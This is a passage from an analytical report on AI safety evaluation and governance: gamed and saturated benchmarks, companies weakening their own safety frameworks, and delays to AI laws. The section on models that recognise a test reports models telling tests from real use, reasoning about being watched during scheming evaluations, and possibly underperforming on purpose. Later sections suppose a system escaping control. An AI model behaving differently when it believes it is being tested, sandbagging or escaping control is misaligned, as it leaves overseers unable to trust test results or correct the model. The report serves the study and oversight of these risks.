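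It is harder to establish whether companies choose tests for this reason. The closest thing to evidence in the study concerns BBQ, a test of bias. BBQ includes questions with clear answers, which its creators added only for comparison, and scores on them have a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind still reported results on those questions as a measure of safety, though this could as easily be a mistake as a strategy.

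A safety test whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. Someone who asks a medical question is safer with a model that avoids misconceptions, however it came to avoid them. But the score isn't evidence that the developer did anything for safety beyond making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't show that a test is good. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the correlations may be different now. They recommend that creators of new safety tests publish the correlation, which would let readers check for the problem themselves.

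### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen, honestly reported test can mislead if the model behaves differently during the test than in real use. Bengio and colleagues say that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often exploit loopholes in tests and distinguish tests from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

The most careful recent measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use is *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project by the research programme LASR Labs with two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute. The team gathered 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score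 0.5.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each got their highest score from their newest model tested. OpenAI's scores rose from 0.78 to 0.83 over three releases, and Google's rose from 0.76 to 0.87 over two. Anthropic's rose from 0.76 to 0.89, but its lowest-scoring model is small and its highest-scoring model is large, so size may explain some of that increase.

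These figures depend on details of the method. Records of Claude's work looked more like real use to every model that judged them, and Li and colleagues found that changing which model produced the real-use records could change the rankings. They partly corrected for this in some comparisons. They also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, and a model might have this ability without ever using it.

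Other measurements look for awareness that nobody has prompted. Li and colleagues cite several.

- In 2025, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, which means secretly working against its users or developer.
- Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model, described spoken awareness rising from 20% to 80% over the course of training.
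- Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, which doesn't prove that they fail to notice them.

Anthropic now also examines its models' internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit records, awareness of being tested was linked to a concrete choice by the model. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%.

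The safety implications of these percentages depend on how the model's choices changed, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of that. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in the test is real. It might also do badly on purpose when a test measures dangerous abilities. A reader who knows only that awareness has increased therefore can't tell whether to trust a good result less or a bad result less. Li and colleagues do cite evidence that awareness makes some difference. In experiments by several teams, including Anthropic's, changing the internal activity linked to awareness also changed how safely a model behaved.

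Carmakers that cheated on emissions tests had to write software to recognise them, but an AI developer may unintentionally build a model that recognises safety tests. This ability seems to come with general capability. If so, competition to build more capable models weakens safety tests as a side effect, and this affects developers that never game a test as much as those that do.

### Telling gaming from saturation

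Many tests lose their usefulness simply because models improve. Once nearly all models get nearly everything right, their scores no longer distinguish them. Its creators called Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, the toughest test in the world. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that Google's Gemini 3 nevertheless reached 48.4% on it. That score was well short of saturation, but high for a test designed to be at the limit of AI's abilities.

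Saturation would happen even without competition or dishonesty, because the ability behind the scores is real. Fresh questions of the same kind usually distinguish saturation from gaming, since a model that has improved will do about as well on them, while a model trained for the old questions will do worse. This check fails when a developer has trained on the general style of a test, as in the Arena experiment. Evaluators then need a different test of the same ability, and an improvement that appears on only one of the two tests is a warning sign. Neither check reveals intent, since test questions can get into training data by accident.

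A saturated safety test can do harm if people keep relying on it. A model that refuses every request in an old test may only be able to resist the attacks that the test's creators knew about. By contrast, when a model gets nearly everything right on a test of dangerous knowledge, the test can't show that the model falls short of a dangerous level, so the developer has to build a harder test or assume that the model has reached that level.

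### Laws that rely on a proxy

Legislators, like test designers, rely on proxies. A speed limit of 55 is a proxy for safe driving. It is easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, although some people drive dangerously at 50 and others safely at 60. Governance misspecification occurs when such a proxy fails, so that the rule is still in force but no longer serves its purpose.

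In 1992, the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which added royalties to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in homes, but they never did. The Act's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court decided that the Act didn't cover the Rio because it copied music only from hard drives. The court recognised that this reading would make the law ineffective, since any manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer first.

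The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 failed because the Soviet Union deliberately avoided its terms. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that would travel along an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so they were never technically "in orbit". The two countries did not agree on a ban that covered such missiles until 1979.

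The Recording Act resembles a saturated test because technological change made its definition outdated, while the treaty resembles a gamed test. A proxy can also be too broad. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to break a website's terms of service, and prosecutors charged people for doing so before courts narrowed the law's meaning.

Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a proxy for danger. The proxy was more reliable when developers improved models mainly by training bigger ones. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refinement after the initial training and from letting models use more computing power while they answer. A threshold based on training doesn't count the computing power used to answer. More models could therefore become dangerous without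 reaching the threshold, and an unchanged law would provide less protection.

A law that required safety tests would have both weaknesses. If it didn't specify which version of a model to test, how many times and under which scoring rule, a developer could comply by publishing its most flattering result. Legislators can reduce the risk by stating a law's purpose in its text and reviewing its definitions often. But courts may interpret a broad purpose differently, and each review gives companies another chance to lobby for a weaker rule. Test creators can adapt faster. A leaderboard's organisers could take a week to ban companies from withdrawing scores, if they were willing to upset the companies that benefit.

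### What it costs to repair a test

Keeping questions secret is the most obvious defence against training on them. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their exam, and Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set for checking whether models have adapted to the public one. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines the risks of private testing, counts the Arena as a private evaluator because its organisers hide part of the process.

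Tests are also hard to keep secret with closed models, because the questions have to pass through the developer's own service. Singh and colleagues note that a developer that connects its model to the Arena this way can collect every request the model receives. So even if a test is hidden from everyone else, the company being tested may have the questions, unless it agrees not to keep them.

Replacing questions regularly limits the damage from a leak but costs money each time. Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Anyone can easily invent and check those tasks. Questions that need experts, such as those in the WMDP tests, cost far more. New questions also make it harder to compare a new model's score with an old one's.

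Selective reporting is cheaper to fix. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every score permanently and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. These rules would cost the organisers almost nothing. Developers would have less freedom to test unfinished models privately, and those that disliked the terms could stop taking part.

None of this prevents a model from recognising a test, because a secret or brand-new question can still look like an exam question. Li and colleagues suggest publishing each test's results with a measure of how recognisable the test is, so that readers know how much to trust the results. Researchers could study a model's internal activity without asking it anything, but outsiders can't do this with a closed model unless its developer gives them access.

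Giving outside evaluators that kind of access could address more of these weaknesses than any other remedy. They can choose the version and the settings, repeat a test until luck averages out, and report results that the developer would have left out. Some of this already happens, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests by the independent evaluator METR. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that AI had made research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast, an estimate that no public test could have produced.

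Developers also sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions of their own. In the same system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low", up from "very low", after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. The company still released the model, so the admission may not have hurt it much.

Access takes up engineers' time, exposes the developer's secrets, and requires weeks that a company rushing to release a model may not want to give. It also doesn't settle what happens after a bad result. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have reached it.

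For now, most outside evaluators need the developer's permission, and a developer that dislikes their findings can invite someone else next time. A law could require developers to give evaluators access, but it would have to define access, and a reluctant company might meet that definition by giving evaluators a few days and a restricted account.

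## How companies rewrite their own safety commitments

An unwelcome test result protects people only if the developer acts on it. Most leading developers have published a safety framework that sets out how they would respond. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, so it may drop a promise that starts to hurt its business.

### What a framework contains and who can change it

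Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each list the capabilities to test for, such as giving people with a basic science degree significant help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards or delays that follow if a model has them. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* recounts that the major American developers promised world leaders at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would maintain and follow these documents. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to companies' safety policies.

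Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and log the differences. No outsider can block a change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October securities filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule even the trust.

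Other companies have similar arrangements. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine developers by seven outside experts, urges OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It also says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted. Some laws now require large developers to publish a safety framework but let each company decide most of what it contains.

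### What changed in twelve revisions

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven had published more than one labelled version, and Zhu traced 12 revisions in detail.

1. Zhu listed every commitment in the old version, counting any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "must" down to "may".
2. Zhu looked for each commitment in the new version and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. A relocated commitment survives only in another document or in a list of recommendations. Zhu recorded new commitments separately.
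3. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a result. Replacing "will be updated" with "may be updated if deemed necessary" is material, but rewording at the same strength isn't.
4. Zhu compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

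Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated one. Zhu counts a commitment that became stronger in one way and weaker in another as weakened. Without those cases, the share is 70%. The companies also added 173 commitments. Counting every addition as a strengthening would lower the 75% to about 48%, but adding a promise to publish a report doesn't make up for dropping a promise to stop training.

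| Revision | Commitments in old version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Silent changes, strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
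| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, four revisions together | 175 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account published |

By Zhu's counts, the 12 revisions weakened or removed from the framework about 43% of all the commitments in the old versions, a total that includes those that didn't change. The share was 81% for Anthropic's version 3.0, which left only nine of 69 commitments materially unchanged, and 15% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1.

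### How much the companies disclosed

A silent revision is a material change that the company's own account doesn't identify. Many accounts name a group of commitments without saying how they changed. Zhu therefore calculated two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, including additions, the companies announced 140, partly announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate, which counts every change that wasn't fully announced, is 64%. The lenient rate, which counts only changes left out entirely, is 30%.

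Google DeepMind only partly announced one of its changes. One of its thresholds had been AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates, and the company said only that it had sharpened its definitions. OpenAI silently dropped a promise to keep enabling external research and government access, leaving only a clause that lets the company decide whether to use outside evaluators. None of the 12 items in its changelog mentioned this.

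On the strict reading, companies were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, they were silent about 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but they described weakenings more vaguely.

A redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would prevent most of this. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines. It has done so for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision.

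The study has several weaknesses. Zhu was the only person who classified the changes. A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models carried out all the independent checks. Anthropic makes Claude, and its policy is among those examined. Two of the checking models' classifications matched Zhu's less often than researchers normally require on whether companies had announced a change, partly announced it or made it silently. During the checks, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu moved many changes from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64% and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%, so those figures are more robust.

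Zhu also counts every commitment equally and compares only the texts, so the comparison can't show whether a company still follows a practice it no longer promises, or ignores a promise it has kept in writing. Zhu adds that leaving a change out of a changelog isn't evidence of intent, since the people who write it may just be more eager to describe what they have added.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

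The best-known promise in any framework is from the first version of Anthropic's policy, in September 2023, which committed the company to pause training, delay releases or both whenever its ability to build more capable models exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures for them.

Anthropic loosened this promise in stages. Under version 2.0 (October 2024), the company would "act promptly" to reduce the risk if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classes this change as a silent weakening. In the changelog, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

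That statement had some substance, because version 2.2 kept a narrower pause requirement. Anthropic still had to pause training if a new model was as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security wasn't in place. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also treats the main elements of the original policy as lasting through version 2.2.

Version 2.2, of May 2025, also narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said the main danger at that level was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the model. That reasoning may be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that the company first put it into effect.

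In February 2026, version 3.0 removed the remaining unilateral pause. The original promise lasted 13 months if version 2.0 counts as the failure, or 29 months if version 3.0 does.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the demanding measures are in the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. The company now also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets and not "hard commitments".

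Anthropic still promises to delay in some situations, depending on its competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no rival soon will | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
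| Every rival with such a model can show that it has contained the risk | Delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless rival is level or ahead | No promise to delay, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row is the situation the race models describe, in which stopping lets a less careful developer win. Anthropic can still pause in that situation, as version 3.1 stated more clearly, but it is no longer obliged to.

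In its post about the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, so the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. The political climate had turned against regulation, so the thresholds were unlikely to prompt the government action the company had hoped for. And some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. The policy adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it.

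People at the company were blunter about commercial pressure. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the first policy, said the old rules had put enormous pressure on staff to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he didn't think anyone had made an unreasonable decision because of it. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can weaken the tests it depends on, because finding a dangerous capability would force the company to stop work.

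*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published the same day as the new policy, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy. Anthropic had even warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a contract, but it also means that the original commitment to pause protected people only as long as Anthropic chose to keep it.

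Gallagher mainly objects to a different document, a separate and much thinner compliance framework that Anthropic published just before a California law on safety frameworks took effect. This kept the company's detailed commitments outside the law. In November 2026, critics including the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping the pause, but Zhu found that its account did not identify 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even on the lenient reading.

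Some firm commitments remained. Anthropic still promises to keep its filters against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's choice of what to keep fits the race models' prediction, because those filters are now inexpensive to run and a pause would be expensive.

### Clauses about rivals

OpenAI made its framework depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic removed its pause. In version 2, published in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced the clause, it set four conditions and left itself to judge whether it had met them. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully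 add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 also allows the company to consider how much a release adds to the risk competitors have already created. There is a good case for this when the danger is misuse, because a criminal who can already use an unprotected model gains little from a second one of the same ability.

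This argument is much weaker when the danger comes from the AI system itself. Suppose each company's most advanced system has a 10% chance of escaping control, independently of the others. With two such systems, the chance that at least one escapes is 19%, so the second company nearly doubles the danger even though its system is no worse than the first company's. Anthropic treats such arguments with some caution, and its board and trust must both explicitly approve a risk report if comparisons with rivals play a major role in a decision to proceed.

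If one developer releases a poorly protected model, these clauses can also allow several others to loosen their safeguards at the same time. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival, but its safeguards could still be weak if the rival has almost none.

The Future of Life Institute's experts found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted that retreat and the companies' overall grades, the highest of which was Anthropic's C+. The institute campaigns against racing to build superintelligence, though the experts assigned the grades. They gave Anthropic's safety framework a B−, the highest mark among the nine companies, so its weakened policy still compared well with the others.

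### Promises that companies broke without rewriting them

Companies can fail to keep a safety commitment without changing its wording. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on issues including security and outside testing, and nine more joined over the following year. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarises an August 2025 study that scored how well all 16 had kept their commitments. The average score was 53%. The original seven averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

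The companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights from theft, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The study scored what companies disclosed, so a company that protected its weights well but kept the details secret would score badly. Such secrecy could explain the low security scores better than it explains the 34.4% average for third-party reporting.

The Midas Project looks for breaches of specific promises. Its best-documented case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. OpenAI rated the model's cybersecurity ability as "High", the first time it had given a model that rating. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's safety framework, the rating should have triggered safeguards to prevent the model itself from acting against OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated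 safeguards, but acknowledged later in the report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. Two outside commentators, Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI may well have intended this, but its reading makes the safeguards depend on an ability the company admits it has no robust way to measure. No independent body could settle the dispute before the model went on sale.

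xAI's case leaves less room for interpretation. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy a model that lied in half or more of its answers on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model. In June 2026 it replaced the number with a general description of acceptable risk, and published no account of the change. The limit therefore lasted about ten months on paper but only a week in practice.

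Companies sometimes report smaller lapses themselves. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it completed one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the added risk minimal. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible, since a rushed test can miss more than a late one, but Anthropic still responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it.

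### Commitments kept at a cost

Companies have also accepted losses to maintain a restriction. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training after the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be dangerous. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Yicai. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not just before release, for models at the most dangerous capability level. The pause is consistent with that rule, although OpenAI had good reasons to stop without it. In September, OpenAI also withheld its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, from release, delaying the income from it.

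Anthropic lost a major customer after it asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and Anthropic gave up the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that the company sought a rehearing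 in October.

The restriction has survived pressure from a government, a harder test than most company promises have faced. But it is narrower than the earlier ban on military uses. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once had such bans and gradually dropped them between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic also can't always tell how the military uses its model. When interviewers asked Amodei about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know what part Claude had played. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's limits, because a person had made the final decision.

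The two companies held firm for different reasons. OpenAI acted after a public incident made the danger hard to deny. Anthropic had staked its reputation on the limits it defended, and abandoning them would probably have upset some of its staff and customers. In both cases, outsiders would have noticed if the company had given way.

### Calls for a slower pace

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute criticised the conditions they attached, which would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the three companies offered to stop first, or defined what would start a pause, what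 would end it or who would decide.

In September, The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported further calls from industry leaders for a coordinated slowdown, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of recklessly rushing towards superintelligence. In late October, after reading Anthropic's securities filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the company would let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what its rivals did, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

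A conditional offer to pause has some value. If every company prefers a joint pause to a race, they only have to verify that everyone has stopped, which is easier than persuading companies that want to race. But the offer requires nothing of a company until someone meets the conditions, so a company that expects no agreement can make it as easily as one that wants a pause.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September could have turned these offers into a commitment, but it sets no limit on speed. It is also voluntary, like the 2023 commitments, on which companies scored an average of 53% after two years.

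### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

Six weeks later, one of the most important thresholds in any framework gave way. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI plausibly a major cause and further acceleration likely.

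Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they give a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, the improvement in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic rewrote this definition in April and again in July, as its models were getting closer to the threshold. In July it clarified that AI tools merely keeping progress from slowing down would not meet the threshold. The company said it was trying to capture the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define.

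By then, the evidence was close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) states that METR, an outside evaluator that saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

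On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing doesn't specify which future models or how much acceleration the company expected. METR had already reported that Anthropic's redactions prevented it from sharing the company's forecasts for future models, so outsiders couldn't check the basis for the decision.

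The declaration weakens the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid meeting it, because the company could have waited for clearer evidence and instead announced the result while trying to sell shares to the public. Meeting the threshold also commits the company to much less than it would have under the 2023 policy. Anthropic's plans at this level include ambitious security research, records of all critical development work that are searched by AI for suspicious behaviour, systematic checks on its models' behaviour, and outside review of its risk reports, but not a pause. Its promise to delay applies if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, which is unlikely when it has several strong competitors.

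Anthropic had already done some of what it planned. It launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October, almost three months early, the company built an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. By Anthropic's own comparison, the system did at least as well as all the participants in the company's reward programme combined. In the November filing, the company said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

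Critics objected less to the filing than to the pursuit of AI that can build itself, which they attacked eight days later in Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic would reply that its rivals are pursuing the same thing. According to Mowshowitz, it told investors that it would lose to them if it didn't succeed.

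### Which changes competition caused

Competition clearly led OpenAI to add its clause about other companies' releases, and Google DeepMind to add its comparison with risks that competitors have already created. A developer without rivals would have had no use for either. Competition was also the main cause of Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause, since the company's central argument was that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace.

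Anthropic's other reasons are harder to separate from competition than they look. The company did learn that its thresholds were ambiguous. It reported that its models passed quick tests of biological knowledge, while a long laboratory trial gave unclear results. But it also said that such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A developer without rivals could wait for the results, so the pace of competition was part of the reason Anthropic's evidence was ambiguous.

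Regulation weakened at least one commitment. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. It changed this to every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning with regulatory obligations. A legal minimum can lead a company that had promised more to do less. A law that requires a company to follow its published framework can also give the company a reason to promise little in that framework, as Anthropic's separate compliance framework shows.

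For many other changes, the cause is unknown. Google DeepMind didn't explain why it removed the figure of "2x", and xAI didn't explain any of its changes. All the companies Zhu studied have rivals, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. The trend over time also does little to identify the cause. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments in revisions before 2026 and 72% in those since, although commercial pressure had hardly eased.

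Competition also doesn't push every revision in the same direction. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and Meta's version 2 each strengthened more commitments than they weakened, and Meta added 57 commitments. Yet in the same revision, Meta changed its response to a high-risk model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Anthropic similarly dropped its promise to pause, then two months later, in April 2026, gave its trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. A review takes some staff time and may embarrass the company, but unlike a pause, it allows the company to keep training its next model.

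## How AI laws are delayed, narrowed or revoked

A company can replace its safety framework as soon as its board agrees. Changing a law usually takes more people and time, and much of the argument happens in public. Still, a government can revoke, postpone or narrow a law, a higher authority can override it, and officials can fail to enforce it. Since 2023, all of these have happened to AI laws except override, which the US Congress has debated but not enacted.

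### Revoking the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they trained one and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order just under 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. According to Abiri, the new administration called the order's requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership.

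The change of government explains the revocation of Biden's order better than competition does, though competition was the stated reason. Biden had faced the same rivalry with China and kept the order. In his farewell address, five days before the revocation, he said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, but also that the technology needed safeguards. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal the order, partly because, it said, the order imposed left-wing ideas on AI development.

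Some of the lost oversight later returned in another form. According to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*, the three companies agreed in May 2026 to share early versions of their models with CAISI, the government's AI standards centre, for assessment before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024. The government can learn more by testing a model itself than by reading the developer's results. But these agreements are voluntary, so a company can leave one without breaking any law, whereas Biden's order relied on a statute that lets the government demand information from industry.

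The shift between January 2025 and May 2026 most likely happened because the models had become more alarming. The same president was in office at both times, and the race with China had not slowed. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities only weeks before the May agreements.

### Postponing Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. Bans on the most harmful uses applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. The largest group of duties covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, mark exams or assess people for loans. Their makers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026.

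The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The law firm Cooley lists the new dates.

| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
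| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Each country's supervised scheme for trying out new AI | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

Cooley reports that industry and member states had both complained about the pace. The official reason for the delay is that standards bodies were late with the technical documents on how to comply, and national governments were late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to the regulation, applying the duties on time would have raised costs without good reason.

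Independent evidence supports part of this. Armangau, in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, quotes the head of the TIC Council, which represents companies that check products against the Act. She said many member states had missed an August 2025 deadline to name their authorities, and could not approve the checking companies until they had named those authorities. These companies earn money from the Act, so they had no obvious interest in exaggerating the problem. A business that wanted to comply in August 2026 might have struggled to prove that it did.

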